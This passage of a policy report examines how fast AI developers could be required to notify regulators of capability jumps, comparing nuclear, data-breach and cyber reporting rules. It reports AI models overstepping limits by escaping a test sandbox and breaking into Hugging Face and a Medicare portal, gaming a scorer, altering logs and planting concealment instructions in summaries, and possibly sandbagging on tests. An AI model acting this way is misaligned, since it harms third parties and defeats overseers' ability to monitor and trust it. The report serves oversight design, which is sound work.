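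One NRC staff member formally objected that the change would reduce openness and leave the agency less aware of events at the plants. Another proposed keeping several of the notices but allowing more than eight hours to file them. The financial case for abolition was also weak. After discounting, the NRC estimated a net benefit of $3.7 million over the remaining life of the country's reactors, a trivial sum for an industry of that size.

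The NRC can do without these notices because its own inspectors work at every plant and operators must file a detailed written report on many events within 60 days. Fist and colleagues propose placing government staff inside AI companies, which would create a similar arrangement. Until something like that exists, officials would depend on capability notices much more than the NRC depends on its telephone notices.

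### Data breaches and cyberattacks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. European regulators interpret "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred. The organisation can send missing details later, and must explain any delay beyond the deadline.

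Organisations responded by reporting too much. In September 2018, four months after the rule took effect, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third concerned breaches that did not need to be reported. Some callers believed that the law covered every breach, while others wanted to be seen as transparent. Organisations tend to over-report when they risk a large fine for failing to report but face no penalty for reporting unnecessarily.

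In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the duty so that organisations would report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. In nuclear power, the regulator also began with a broad duty and a very short deadline, and later cut the duty back.

The NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy, transport and health care, requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages. Each report has to include only what a competent security team could know by then. Within 24 hours of learning of an incident, an organisation sends an early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. By 72 hours, it adds a first assessment of the severity and impact. A final report, including the likely cause, is due a month after that.

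The directive's definition of "significant" also includes incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption or financial loss, so organisations sometimes have to report harm that might never occur. There is little evidence yet on how well they do this. Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for turning the directive into national law.

The United States has struggled to put its cyber incident reporting law into practice. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which organisations and incidents to cover. Khan's complaint about unsettled definitions concerns this law. Nobody has to report under the Act until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's draft, published in April 2024, would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and many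 companies complained that it was too broad. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act could run into the same difficulty because it relies on the Commerce Department to define the models it covers. The 180 days it allows look optimistic compared with CISA's record, although Commerce would be writing rules for only a handful of companies. A law could avoid the risk by including a default definition that applies from the first day until the agency replaces it.

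### What carries over to capability notices

Most reports in these industries concern something that has already happened, such as two companies signing an agreement, a patient falling ill or a hacker copying a file. Larkfield's test on 20 April had also already happened, but officials would care about it only because of what it implies the model could do next. The most relevant experience therefore comes from the minority of reports that involve a similar judgement, such as those on the gas limits at Watts Bar or the risk that an outbreak will spread.

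The Watts Bar operator could settle the question by calculation in less than seven weeks because engineers know how much gas a pump can tolerate. An AI developer such as Larkfield can rule out a leaked answer or a scoring fault just as firmly, but it would find it much harder to establish that a model lacks an ability, because better elicitation might bring that ability out later. A regulator should therefore let a company withdraw a capability notice when it has found a specific error in the test, but not merely because the model failed on a second attempt.

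Annex 2 is the easiest design to adapt. A version for AI might ask four questions:

- Could the new ability contribute to serious harm or substantially speed up AI research?
- Is the gain well above what the company's last quarterly report led officials to expect?
- Can employees outside the testing team use the model, or will they be able to within a month?
- Does the ability exceed what the company's security and safeguards were designed to handle?

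Answering yes to two of the questions would require a notice. Any result on a short list, such as reaching a new danger tier for biological weapons, would require one automatically. Larkfield could answer yes to the first two questions on the evening of 20 April without knowing the answers to the others, so its notice would be due on Friday.

The first two questions are also the most likely to be answered wrongly, because they closely resemble the questions about seriousness and unusualness that performed badly on past outbreaks. The second can be tied to a number, such as five ECI points or a doubled time horizon. Examples would help with the first, which can't be completely reduced to a number. Haustein and colleagues concluded that clearer definitions and more guidance would make Annex 2 more reliable. The third question is less prone to error, because a manager can answer it from the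 company's access records.

Practice also matters. Focal points that used Annex 2 more often agreed with the experts more, although this and national income together explained only 15 per cent of the differences between countries. At the 2026 pace of releases, a developer would complete the form only about seven times a year. The regulator could provide more practice by sending all developers the same invented results every few months and comparing their answers. If one company kept saying no where the others said yes, officials would know before a real case arose that the company might not report it.

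AI regulators would also have much less time to correct a bad rule. The NRC took twenty years to move from its first one-hour deadline to its present system, and the underlying technology changed little in that time. Because AI benchmarks saturate so quickly, a capability law would need a scheduled review at least every year, and the reviewers would need the power to drop triggers that produced only useless notices or add new ones.

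Over-reporting would be a smaller problem in AI. It troubles data protection regulators because they supervise millions of organisations, and it would have troubled CISA because its draft rule covered 300,000. An AI agency would supervise perhaps five or ten, so the law can use a trigger even if most of the reports it produces are false alarms.

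## How much can a developer reliably report within days?

Within four business days, a developer can reliably report what a model did in a test, how staff ran the test, who can use the model and which checks remain. The developer usually can't establish how large the gain is by then, and may not know whether it is real. A deadline also doesn't shorten the time before anyone notices something to report. In a case from the summer of 2026, OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what one of its models had done, and almost four more to tell the government concerned.

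### From a high score to a settled finding

A result like Larkfield's may start with a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves partway through training. Suppose the checkpoint completes 8 of 10 research assignments that would each take a person a week. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 95 per cent. Testing it on 40 assignments would roughly halve that range. The model can work on many assignments at once, but people have to write them. If each takes a researcher a day to write and check, three researchers need two working weeks to produce the other 30.

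Testers also have to look for cheating and for test solutions that appeared in the training data. OpenAI describes an agent (a model working with software tools) that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored and copied it exactly. A scoring program that compared only the two libraries would have given it a perfect score.

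People can usually find such tricks by reading the log of each attempt. If one log takes four hours to read, four people need a week to read forty. AI tools can read much faster, and OpenAI used automated methods to search millions of attempts for misbehaviour. But logs can be unreliable, because some OpenAI models tried to erase or alter theirs to hide cheating. A model's own summary of its work is no more reliable. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2 per cent of the summaries OpenAI monitored contained instructions to conceal mistakes or other bad behaviour, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

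Meanwhile, other staff improve the elicitation by giving the model better tools and instructions. This work could continue indefinitely, since another improvement might always raise the score. Specialists then judge whether the test measures something that matters, and outside evaluators repeat parts of the test once they have secure access.

Little reliable information exists on how long each of these steps takes. Testers spent weeks on Claude Fable 5 before its launch. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, but it was answering a harder question about the company's overall pace.

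OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, may be the best guide for simpler cases. It covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days if a case needs little further work and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. A confidential notice about a test result should take less time to prepare than a public report.

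OpenAI set no fixed timetable for complex cases, although it intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". It said the July intrusion into Hugging Face, its most serious known incident, would have counted as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A law should set the same deadline for the first notice in every case and allow extra time only for the final report. Otherwise, officials could wait longest to learn of the most important cases.

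### Why early results can be too high or too low

Luck, leaked answers and cheating make a model look more capable than it is, while unfinished training and poor tools make it look less capable. A model that recognises a test can also look less capable, because it might deliberately perform badly or behave better than usual.

Direct evidence of deliberate underperformance is harder to find than evidence that models recognise tests. EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025), a press release from critics of Australia's AI policy, quotes an outside researcher who found that GPT-5 "regularly reasons about the purpose of evaluations". The researcher worried that the model might avoid deception only in order to pass. This concern is a reason to distrust reassuring honesty-test results, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was hiding any skills.

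The software around the model also affects its behaviour. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the computer systems around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. Tests without them are useful for judging what the model can do, but a poor guide to how often customers would see such attacks.

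A score that is too low is harder to detect than one that is too high, so a first notice should describe what the model has done and avoid claims about what it can't do.

### When should the clock start?

The table applies five possible starting points to Larkfield, each with a deadline of four business days. It assumes that an automated test had already recorded a high score on 9 April, but nobody read it, and that the company's safety committee waited until mid-May to rule on the result.

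| Starting point | Date at Larkfield | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| When the company should have known | Thursday 9 April, when the unread score appeared | Wednesday 15 April |
| The result itself | Monday 20 April, when testers saw the model succeed | Friday 24 April |
| Reasonable belief | Wednesday 22 April, when they had repeated the result | Tuesday 28 April |
| Knowledge | Wednesday 6 May, when the internal review ended | Tuesday 12 May |
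| Formal determination | Thursday 14 May, when the safety committee ruled | Wednesday 20 May |

The starting point moves the deadline by five weeks. Shortening the deadline from four business days to two would make much less difference.

A formal determination is the weakest choice, because the company controls whether and when to make one. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI officials knew about it but did not disclose it, and the company later said the activity was not a security incident. A law that relied on the company's own classification would have let OpenAI make the same decision legally.

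Starting the deadline from the result is the easiest rule to enforce, since test records carry dates, but the company would have to send a notice for every odd score. If the deadline started when the company should have known, Larkfield in the example would have missed it before any tester saw the result. The date a company should have known is more useful for deciding whether to penalise it for neglecting its own records.

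Reasonable belief is the best of the five, provided the law limits how long a company can take to form one. For example, the law could require a company, within ten days of a result that might qualify, to either file a notice or record its reasons for not filing. Larkfield would then have to decide by 30 April, even if its review was unfinished.

Drafters should also use the same trigger for every reporting deadline in a law. In the version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, but the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger starts only when the developer "discovers" the incident. A company with strong but incomplete evidence could argue that only the 72-hour deadline applied.

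### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models, running as agents, were supposed to work in isolation, but they escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI later published the following dates.

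| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym run; they let the run continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
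| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly |

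OpenAI reported quickly once it had linked the intrusion to its own agents, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. It published its full technical report on 26 August, 37 days after finding the link. The main delay was in finding that link, which took nine days from the start of the intrusion and 23 days from the June alert.

If Moran's seven-day rule had been in force, and the seven days had started when OpenAI found the link, the report would have been due on 27 July. But the bill also covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, so the seven days could have started earlier. Counting from 5 July, when staff knew about the takeover of Artifactory, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. Counting from the June alert, it would have been 4 July. OpenAI could have argued that the bill excludes behaviour a test is designed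 to provoke, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke attacks on its own targets, not on OpenAI's infrastructure.

A capability notice might have reached officials before the intrusion. On Monday 6 July, OpenAI told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about a previously unknown flaw that the agents had found and exploited. OpenAI therefore had evidence of a serious hacking ability before anyone outside the company was attacked. A notice due four business days later would have arrived on Friday 10 July, one day before the intrusion began. Officials could hardly have prevented the intrusion with a day's warning, but they would have understood it much sooner.

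The case also shows why a law must specify whose knowledge counts. On 27 June, the staff who answered the alert recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered. If the reporting period starts only when executives know, a company that communicates badly gets more time to report. The law should count the knowledge of anyone whose job includes testing, monitoring or securing models.

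### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicine got round the blocks on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The model reached files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

The company discovered this in mid-August while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face intrusion. It told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The total delay was 84 days. If OpenAI discovered it on 15 August, about 58 of those days passed before the discovery and 26 after. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have brought the report forward by 23 days, but the government would still have waited about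 61.

OpenAI spent the last 26 days investigating. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it had wanted to give the agencies a complete account but later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days.

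The government then lost more time. OpenAI had sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister for the public service said the inbox tended to attract hoaxes. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Those twelve days are three times the gap between Larkfield's test and its notice. A law on capability notices should therefore set up a secure channel with someone on duty to read the notices.

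In two less serious cases, Mediafax reports, OpenAI took ten days to discover that a model had used an access key it found exposed online, and 22 days to discover that another had put instructions in its own summaries to ignore developers' messages. In all four cases, discovery alone took longer than the seven days that Moran's bill allows for a report, though four cases from one company can't establish a typical delay.

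Capability gains may be quicker to find than misbehaviour, because testers are looking for them. But a gain from new tools can go unnoticed until someone retests the old model. A reporting deadline should therefore come with a duty to check for gains. If a company had to test every model in internal use at least every 30 days, and gains occurred at random times, a gain would occur an average of 15 days before the next test. The company should also have to review security alerts and unusual scores within a few days.

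### How often would an early notice be wrong?

A fairly accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if real jumps are rare. Suppose 1 in 20 checkpoints is a true capability jump. A test catches 90 per cent of the jumps and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other checkpoints. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is a real jump is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 per cent

A second test with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first test's, raises this to 81 per cent for checkpoints that both tests flag. The table shows rounded results for five developers that each test 40 checkpoints a year, which gives 200 checkpoints and 10 real jumps.

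| When companies file a notice | Notices a year | Real jumps reported | False alarms | Real jumps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one test flags a checkpoint | 28 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Only after a second test agrees | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Waiting for the second test removes almost all the false alarms, but it delays every notice and misses another real jump. These percentages depend heavily on how common jumps are: half of the first test's flags would be right if 1 in 10 checkpoints were a jump, but only 8 per cent if 1 in 100 were.

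The second test is much less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If half of the false alarms come from leaked answers that also appear in the second test, the chance that a checkpoint flagged by both tests is a real jump falls from 81 to 44 per cent. Running the same assignments again would not help, so different people should write new ones and score them differently.

The attempts must also be independent, because ten successes might otherwise be one discovery that agents had copied nine times. OpenAI found that models in training had read notes left by other agents in Artifactory and used them to improve their own answers. The company recognised that this could undermine the assumption that test examples are independent.

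### A staged notice for Larkfield

A staged report lets the company file after the first test and add the second result when it is available. In this example, Larkfield sends an update after a week and a fuller report four weeks after the first notice.

| | First notice, 24 April | Update, 1 May | Report, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The model completed 8 of 10 week-long research assignments | Six successes stand; in the other two, the model copied old answers | The model completed 22 of 40 new assignments |
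| Comparison | The model in the April report could manage about a day's work | With the same tools, the old model completed one of the ten | Time horizon of about a week, with a wide margin of error |
| Checks | Staff have repeated the main result but have not looked for leaked answers | Staff have read all ten logs; the review continues | The review is complete; outside evaluators have begun work |
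| Access | 12 testers | Research teams will get access on 4 May | 300 researchers; a third of research computing runs autonomously |
| Cause | Unknown | Probably a change in tuning | Mostly tuning, partly new tools |
| Chance that the gain is real | 70 per cent | 85 per cent | 97 per cent |

Larkfield can take almost everything in the first notice from its test records and access list. Only the last line, its estimate of how likely the gain is to be real, needs much judgement. Officials could later compare all the companies' estimates with what happened. If only a third of the gains rated 70 per cent likely turned out to be real, officials would know to discount such estimates.

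The update is the most important stage for correcting mistakes. Larkfield had to remove two of its eight successes, and it could warn officials before the research teams started using the model. If the second test had gone badly without revealing a specific fault in the first, the company should have marked the notice as unconfirmed and left it open.

Even after a month, Larkfield can't reliably report the limit of its model's abilities. The model succeeded in 22 out of 40 attempts, so its true success rate on assignments like these could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent, and better tools might raise it. Larkfield would have to report the outside evaluators' findings in a later update.

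Moran's bill would allow this kind of report, but its wording is confusing because it requires a "detailed description" within seven days, yet requires information only "to the extent known". A cautious lawyer might advise the company to spend all seven days collecting details. Asking for a brief description first would remove the incentive to wait.

### When officials act on a mistaken notice

Staging can't stop officials from acting too soon. Suppose they are considering whether to suspend a model because of a notice. If the gain is real, suspension prevents some harm, and if it is false, the company and its customers bear a cost for nothing. When the chance that the gain is real is *p*, suspension is worthwhile on average if

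harm prevented ÷ cost of a mistaken suspension > (1 − *p*) / *p*

After one test, with *p* at 32 per cent, the harm prevented would have to be more than twice the harm from a mistake to justify acting. After two independent tests, it would have to be only about a quarter of the harm from a mistake. Officials should therefore respond to a first notice mainly with reversible steps that impose little burden, such as limiting who can copy the weights or arranging a government test. They may still need to act at once if the possible harm is very large.

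Early statements can also be wrong about facts that seem simple, even if the developer is honest. On 17 July, OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims of the Hugging Face intrusion. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the models responsible, but six days later the company found and shut down another version.

Corrections may not reach everyone who saw the first notice. Under Moran's bill, congressional leaders would hear about an urgent report days before a one-week update could arrive. The agency should keep a list of everyone who receives a first notice and send them every correction, with the changes marked.

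## Would the duty discourage testing or candour?

The duty could discourage both testing and candour. If it begins only when a company knows or reasonably believes that its model has improved, the company has a reason to find out late or not at all. If the penalties are heavy, the company also has a reason to report everything and leave officials to work out which notice matters. A law can prevent most of this by requiring tests and records, sending in outside examiners and protecting employees who speak up. The secrecy objection is harder to answer, because a notice is due when very few people know of the gain. There is no record yet of how developers would respond to such a duty.

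### Testing less, later or badly

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an untested Larkfield model has a reportable gain, and that filing a notice would cost the company $10 million in delays and staff time. Testing the model then has an expected cost of $3 million, plus the cost of the test. Leaving it untested costs nothing, because the duty to notify never begins. Heavier penalties for late notices wouldn't encourage testing, since they apply only to a company that knows or believes its model has a reportable gain.

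Making a test compulsory reduces the incentive to skip it. If the maximum daily penalty of $2 million in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) applied to a skipped test, and the regulator had an even chance of discovering the violation after 30 days, the expected penalty would be $30 million. The law could also presume that a company knows whatever a skipped test would have shown. The reporting deadline would then run from the day the test was due.

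Companies have their own reasons to test some abilities. Larkfield can't sell a programming model, or use it to build the next one, without knowing how well it programs. It has much less commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. Compulsory tests are therefore most important for dangerous abilities that bring the company no revenue.

Larkfield could also give its research teams the model on 4 May but schedule the research test for 29 May, which would allow 25 days of use before anyone had a result to report. A law could require the main tests before anyone outside the testing team gets access, in addition to regular retests. It would also have to stop companies from testing badly. A company might technically comply by testing the model with a bare prompt and get a reassuringly low score, so testers should have to use at least the tools that the company's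 own engineers use.

Another way to protect testing is to exempt whatever happens during a test, as the AI Kill Switch Act broadly does. The Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test. That exemption can't work for a capability notice, because companies discover most gains by testing. A company could also label almost any internal use a test.

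### Small steps and vague records

Measuring each gain from the last notified level stops a company from avoiding notice by spreading one large improvement over several releases. The company could still spread it over several models. One Larkfield model might become good at finding software flaws and another at writing attacks that exploit them, with neither improving enough to require a notice. Together, they could complete an attack that no earlier model could. The baseline should therefore be the best result that staff can get from any model or combination of models.

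Only measured results should reset the baseline. If a forecast in a quarterly report could also raise it, Larkfield could predict a dramatic gain every quarter and never owe a notice.

Vague notes are harder to prevent. If a tester writes "promising, look again in June" instead of "8 out of 10", an investigator will struggle to prove what the company believed. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas and order a company to produce material it had left out. But it doesn't specify which test records a company must create or how long it must keep them. ARI would penalise a developer that failed to keep the required records. A useful minimum would be the date, the exact version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts, the score and the complete logs.

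Because Moran's bill preserves attorney-client privilege, a company might also hide results by asking its lawyers to commission the most sensitive tests and then claiming that the results are confidential legal advice. The law should treat test results as ordinary business records, no matter who ordered them.

### Examiners and employees

Records help only if someone outside the company reads them. ARI wants a standing government team at each developer, similar to the teams the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. The team's testers could discover that a model had crossed a threshold without the company responding, and its examiners could discover that the company had never run the test.

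Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes independent evaluators with access to a developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. It acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires whichever evaluator demands the least. To prevent this, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random. Khan raises a simpler possibility, which is that the government could assess the roughly five frontier developers itself, so that companies wouldn't be paying their own auditors.

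External checks may come before any statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could ask about unreported gains if their contracts allowed it.

Examiners are more likely to catch staff who water down test records regularly than staff who do it once. Suppose Larkfield keeps 200 test records a year and an examiner reads 20 of them at random. If staff have watered down ten records, the examiner has a 66 per cent chance of reading at least one of them, but if they have watered down only the record that matters, the chance is 10 per cent.

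An employee who saw the original result could report it, but would need protection from dismissal. Moran's bill has no section on whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Act does create a confidential channel for reporting incidents, which anyone can use, but drops the whistleblower protections in the earlier discussion draft. Those protections covered the whole industry, and employees could not sign them away.

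State law fills part of the gap. Fist and colleagues explain that California protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A successful research test is not in itself a catastrophic danger, so today a Larkfield employee who told officials about the April result might have no protection. If the law required a notice, concealing the result would be illegal, and the employee would have a much stronger claim to protection. Khan warns that terms such as "severe risk" are too vague to support a retaliation case. A capability law could avoid that problem by expressly protecting anyone who reports a missing notice, a skipped test or an altered record.

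### Burying the important notice

Under Moran's bill, Larkfield's April report could be due on 27 April. If the company waited until its quarterly report on 15 July, it would be 79 days late and could owe up to $158 million. An unnecessary report would take a few days' work, so a cautious lawyer would advise reporting almost everything, as data-protection lawyers did in Europe.

If the five developers in the earlier example reported every checkpoint they tested, officials would have to find 10 real jumps among 200 notices, instead of 9 among 28.

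The bill softens the penalty by requiring Commerce to consider culpability and good-faith efforts to comply. But it gives companies a second reason to over-report, because officials generally can't use the information in a report against the company that sent it. If Larkfield included an embarrassing account of its security in a long report, an agency that later wanted to penalise the company for poor security would have to show it had learned the facts elsewhere.

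A company can also bury a gain inside a single notice. Larkfield might send 300 pages and mention the week-long research assignments on page 212. ARI would penalise only knowingly false statements and missing records, and everything in that notice could be true. Anthropic's proposed ban on "materially misleading" statements would cover it better. The form could also be limited to one page, with the largest gain listed first. A developer that files several notices in a quarter could be required to rank them by importance. Investigators could then compare the ranking with what executives did, such as which model they gave the most computing power.

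### How each proposal treats an honest report

| Proposal | Fastest report of a harmless gain | Use of a report against the company | Penalties | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | 7 days, for listed capabilities | Barred in court and for regulation or enforcement, with exceptions | Up to $2 million, for each day | No protection |
| ARI | Four business days, for a material change in research automation | No penalty for a truthful disclosure alone | For knowingly false statements and missing records | Protection in statute |
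| Anthropic's framework | Next risk report, at least every six months | No immunity for complying | Rise with repeated violations and global revenue | Anonymous internal channels; ban on retaliation |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No fixed deadline | No blanket safe harbour | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount | Ban on retaliation |

Moran's protection is the broadest. Nobody could use a report, or material the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. These restrictions would still apply if Commerce shared a report with another agency.

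There are three exceptions. Officials may use the information to prevent or reduce a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty. The company also remains liable for its conduct if somebody can prove the case with information obtained independently.

These terms would do little to reassure a company that has a capability gain to report. A company reporting a theft may worry that a regulator will fine it for poor security, and Moran's bill would largely prevent that. But a company reporting a capability gain has usually done nothing wrong, so it is more likely to worry that officials will delay the model's release or restrict its use. The exception for public safety would still let them do so.

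### Can a regulator gain enough from a report it can't use?

A notice that can't lead to a fine can still serve as an early warning. Officials who received Larkfield's notice could still test the model, warn other agencies and respond to a danger. Learning about the model in April is well worth giving up the chance of a fine.

Limiting how Commerce can use the notice would make routine supervision harder. Suppose the notice shows that Larkfield gave 300 researchers the model before finishing the checks in its own safety framework. If that created no clear risk to national security or public safety, Commerce could not use the notice to punish the breach. It might not even be able to demand monthly reports, because Larkfield could argue that Commerce was using information from the notice to regulate it. Commerce would have to get the same facts from an examiner, a whistleblower or a separate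 report, and keep careful records to show that this evidence did not come from the notice.

ARI's rule suits a capability notice better. It protects a company from punishment for telling the truth and for mistakes it finds and corrects in good faith. But the regulator could follow up a filing with an examination, and the findings could lead to tighter reporting obligations or count against the company's compliance with its own framework. A good compromise would copy Moran's ban on using a report as evidence and leave officials free to ask for more tests, more records and more frequent reports.

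### Thieves, rivals and officials

A leaked notice could help a competitor as well as a thief, even if it contained no technical details. If a competitor learned that Larkfield's model could do a week's research, it could stop wondering whether the goal was achievable and move more staff and computing power towards it. A mistaken notice could also lead competitors to speed up in response to a gain that hadn't happened.

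The added risk of a leak depends on how many people already know. Suppose each person who knows the result has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. With Larkfield's 12 testers, the chance of a leak is about 11 per cent. Telling ten officials and the ten congressional leaders named in Moran's bill would raise it to about 28 per cent. Once 300 researchers use the model in late May, the chance is about 95 per cent, and telling another twenty people barely raises it. Secrecy is therefore a serious objection to a fast notice but not to a quarterly report.

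The list of recipients could also grow. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says state attorneys general may opt in to receive reports under that bill. If capability notices followed the same rule and all fifty opted in, the chance of an early leak in this example would double to 56 per cent. If the notices were kept in a central file, one successful intruder could learn about every company's unreleased models.

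Officials might also misuse the information. Moran's bill would let Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies, so those agencies could learn from a notice where to find a model with exceptional hacking skills. Officials might also hold back one company's model while allowing a rival's. June's order against Anthropic's models makes arbitrary intervention a practical concern. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described that month as "an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" of frontier AI.

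The risk of intervention would be greater if officials used notices in licensing decisions. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that expected its notice to delay approval would have more reason to test late. The law could state that filing a notice does not by itself postpone a release, so officials who wanted a delay would have to justify it separately.

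### Publishing the figures instead

Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, want companies to voluntarily publish figures on general capabilities, on AI's ability to do research and on how far it has automated their own work. The figures would include the gap between a company's public models and those it uses internally. They oppose requiring this disclosure by law and would reserve mandates mainly for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

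They consider the secrecy concerns manageable. Leading companies in the United States and China probably know most industry-wide technical figures already, so publishing them would change little. Information about how far a particular company has automated its research is more sensitive, but they think the public interest outweighs the commercial harm. They also point out that openness was once normal. OpenAI, for example, published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020.

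Publication has advantages over a confidential notice. Independent researchers could check the figures, and nobody could leak or secretly exploit them. But it depends on companies volunteering bad news, and Fist and colleagues say that companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. A company that published alone would also help rivals that did not, which conflicts with Fist and colleagues' principle that policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious developers.

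They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, which they consider less suitable for publication. A capability notice would often concern such a breakthrough. They also accept that some sensitive information may be suitable only for the US government, and they speak well of Moran's bill, which would require companies to report some abilities to automate AI research. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to compulsory publication of routine metrics than to a rare, confidential notice.

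### What the developers would accept

OpenAI has moved towards compulsory rules but has not proposed a capability notice. Its blueprint, published in June, would require incident reports only for deployed models, which excludes Larkfield's. It would also have developers give CAISI, the government's testing centre, "appropriate" measurements of AI's progress in improving itself, and outside assessors would check them periodically. It sets no deadline for reporting a sudden change.

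By September the company wanted faster warnings about some incidents. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The reporting duties he supported would begin when something goes wrong. Companies would have to notify affected organisations promptly if a model broke through their security during development or testing. He also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but said OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

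Anthropic's framework comes closer on content but is slower. Its six-monthly risk reports would describe material changes in capability since the last report, but would cover internal models only if those were substantially riskier than the ones customers use. After a capability gain, officials would wait about three months on average for the next report, plus any time needed to prepare it. Anthropic accepts that faster progress may require more frequent reports, but by then officials might already have missed the start of the acceleration.

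In the autumn, Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The bill doesn't include a capability notice, but these limits could make one easier for companies to accept because they would reduce the danger of arbitrary intervention.

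### A notice that reveals less

A first notice can leave out what rivals want most, such as the training method. The company could use a code name for the model and keep the technical records on its own premises for examiners to inspect. A few named officials would read the notice, and the system would log each time they opened it. Congressional leaders could receive industry-wide totals unless the danger was urgent.

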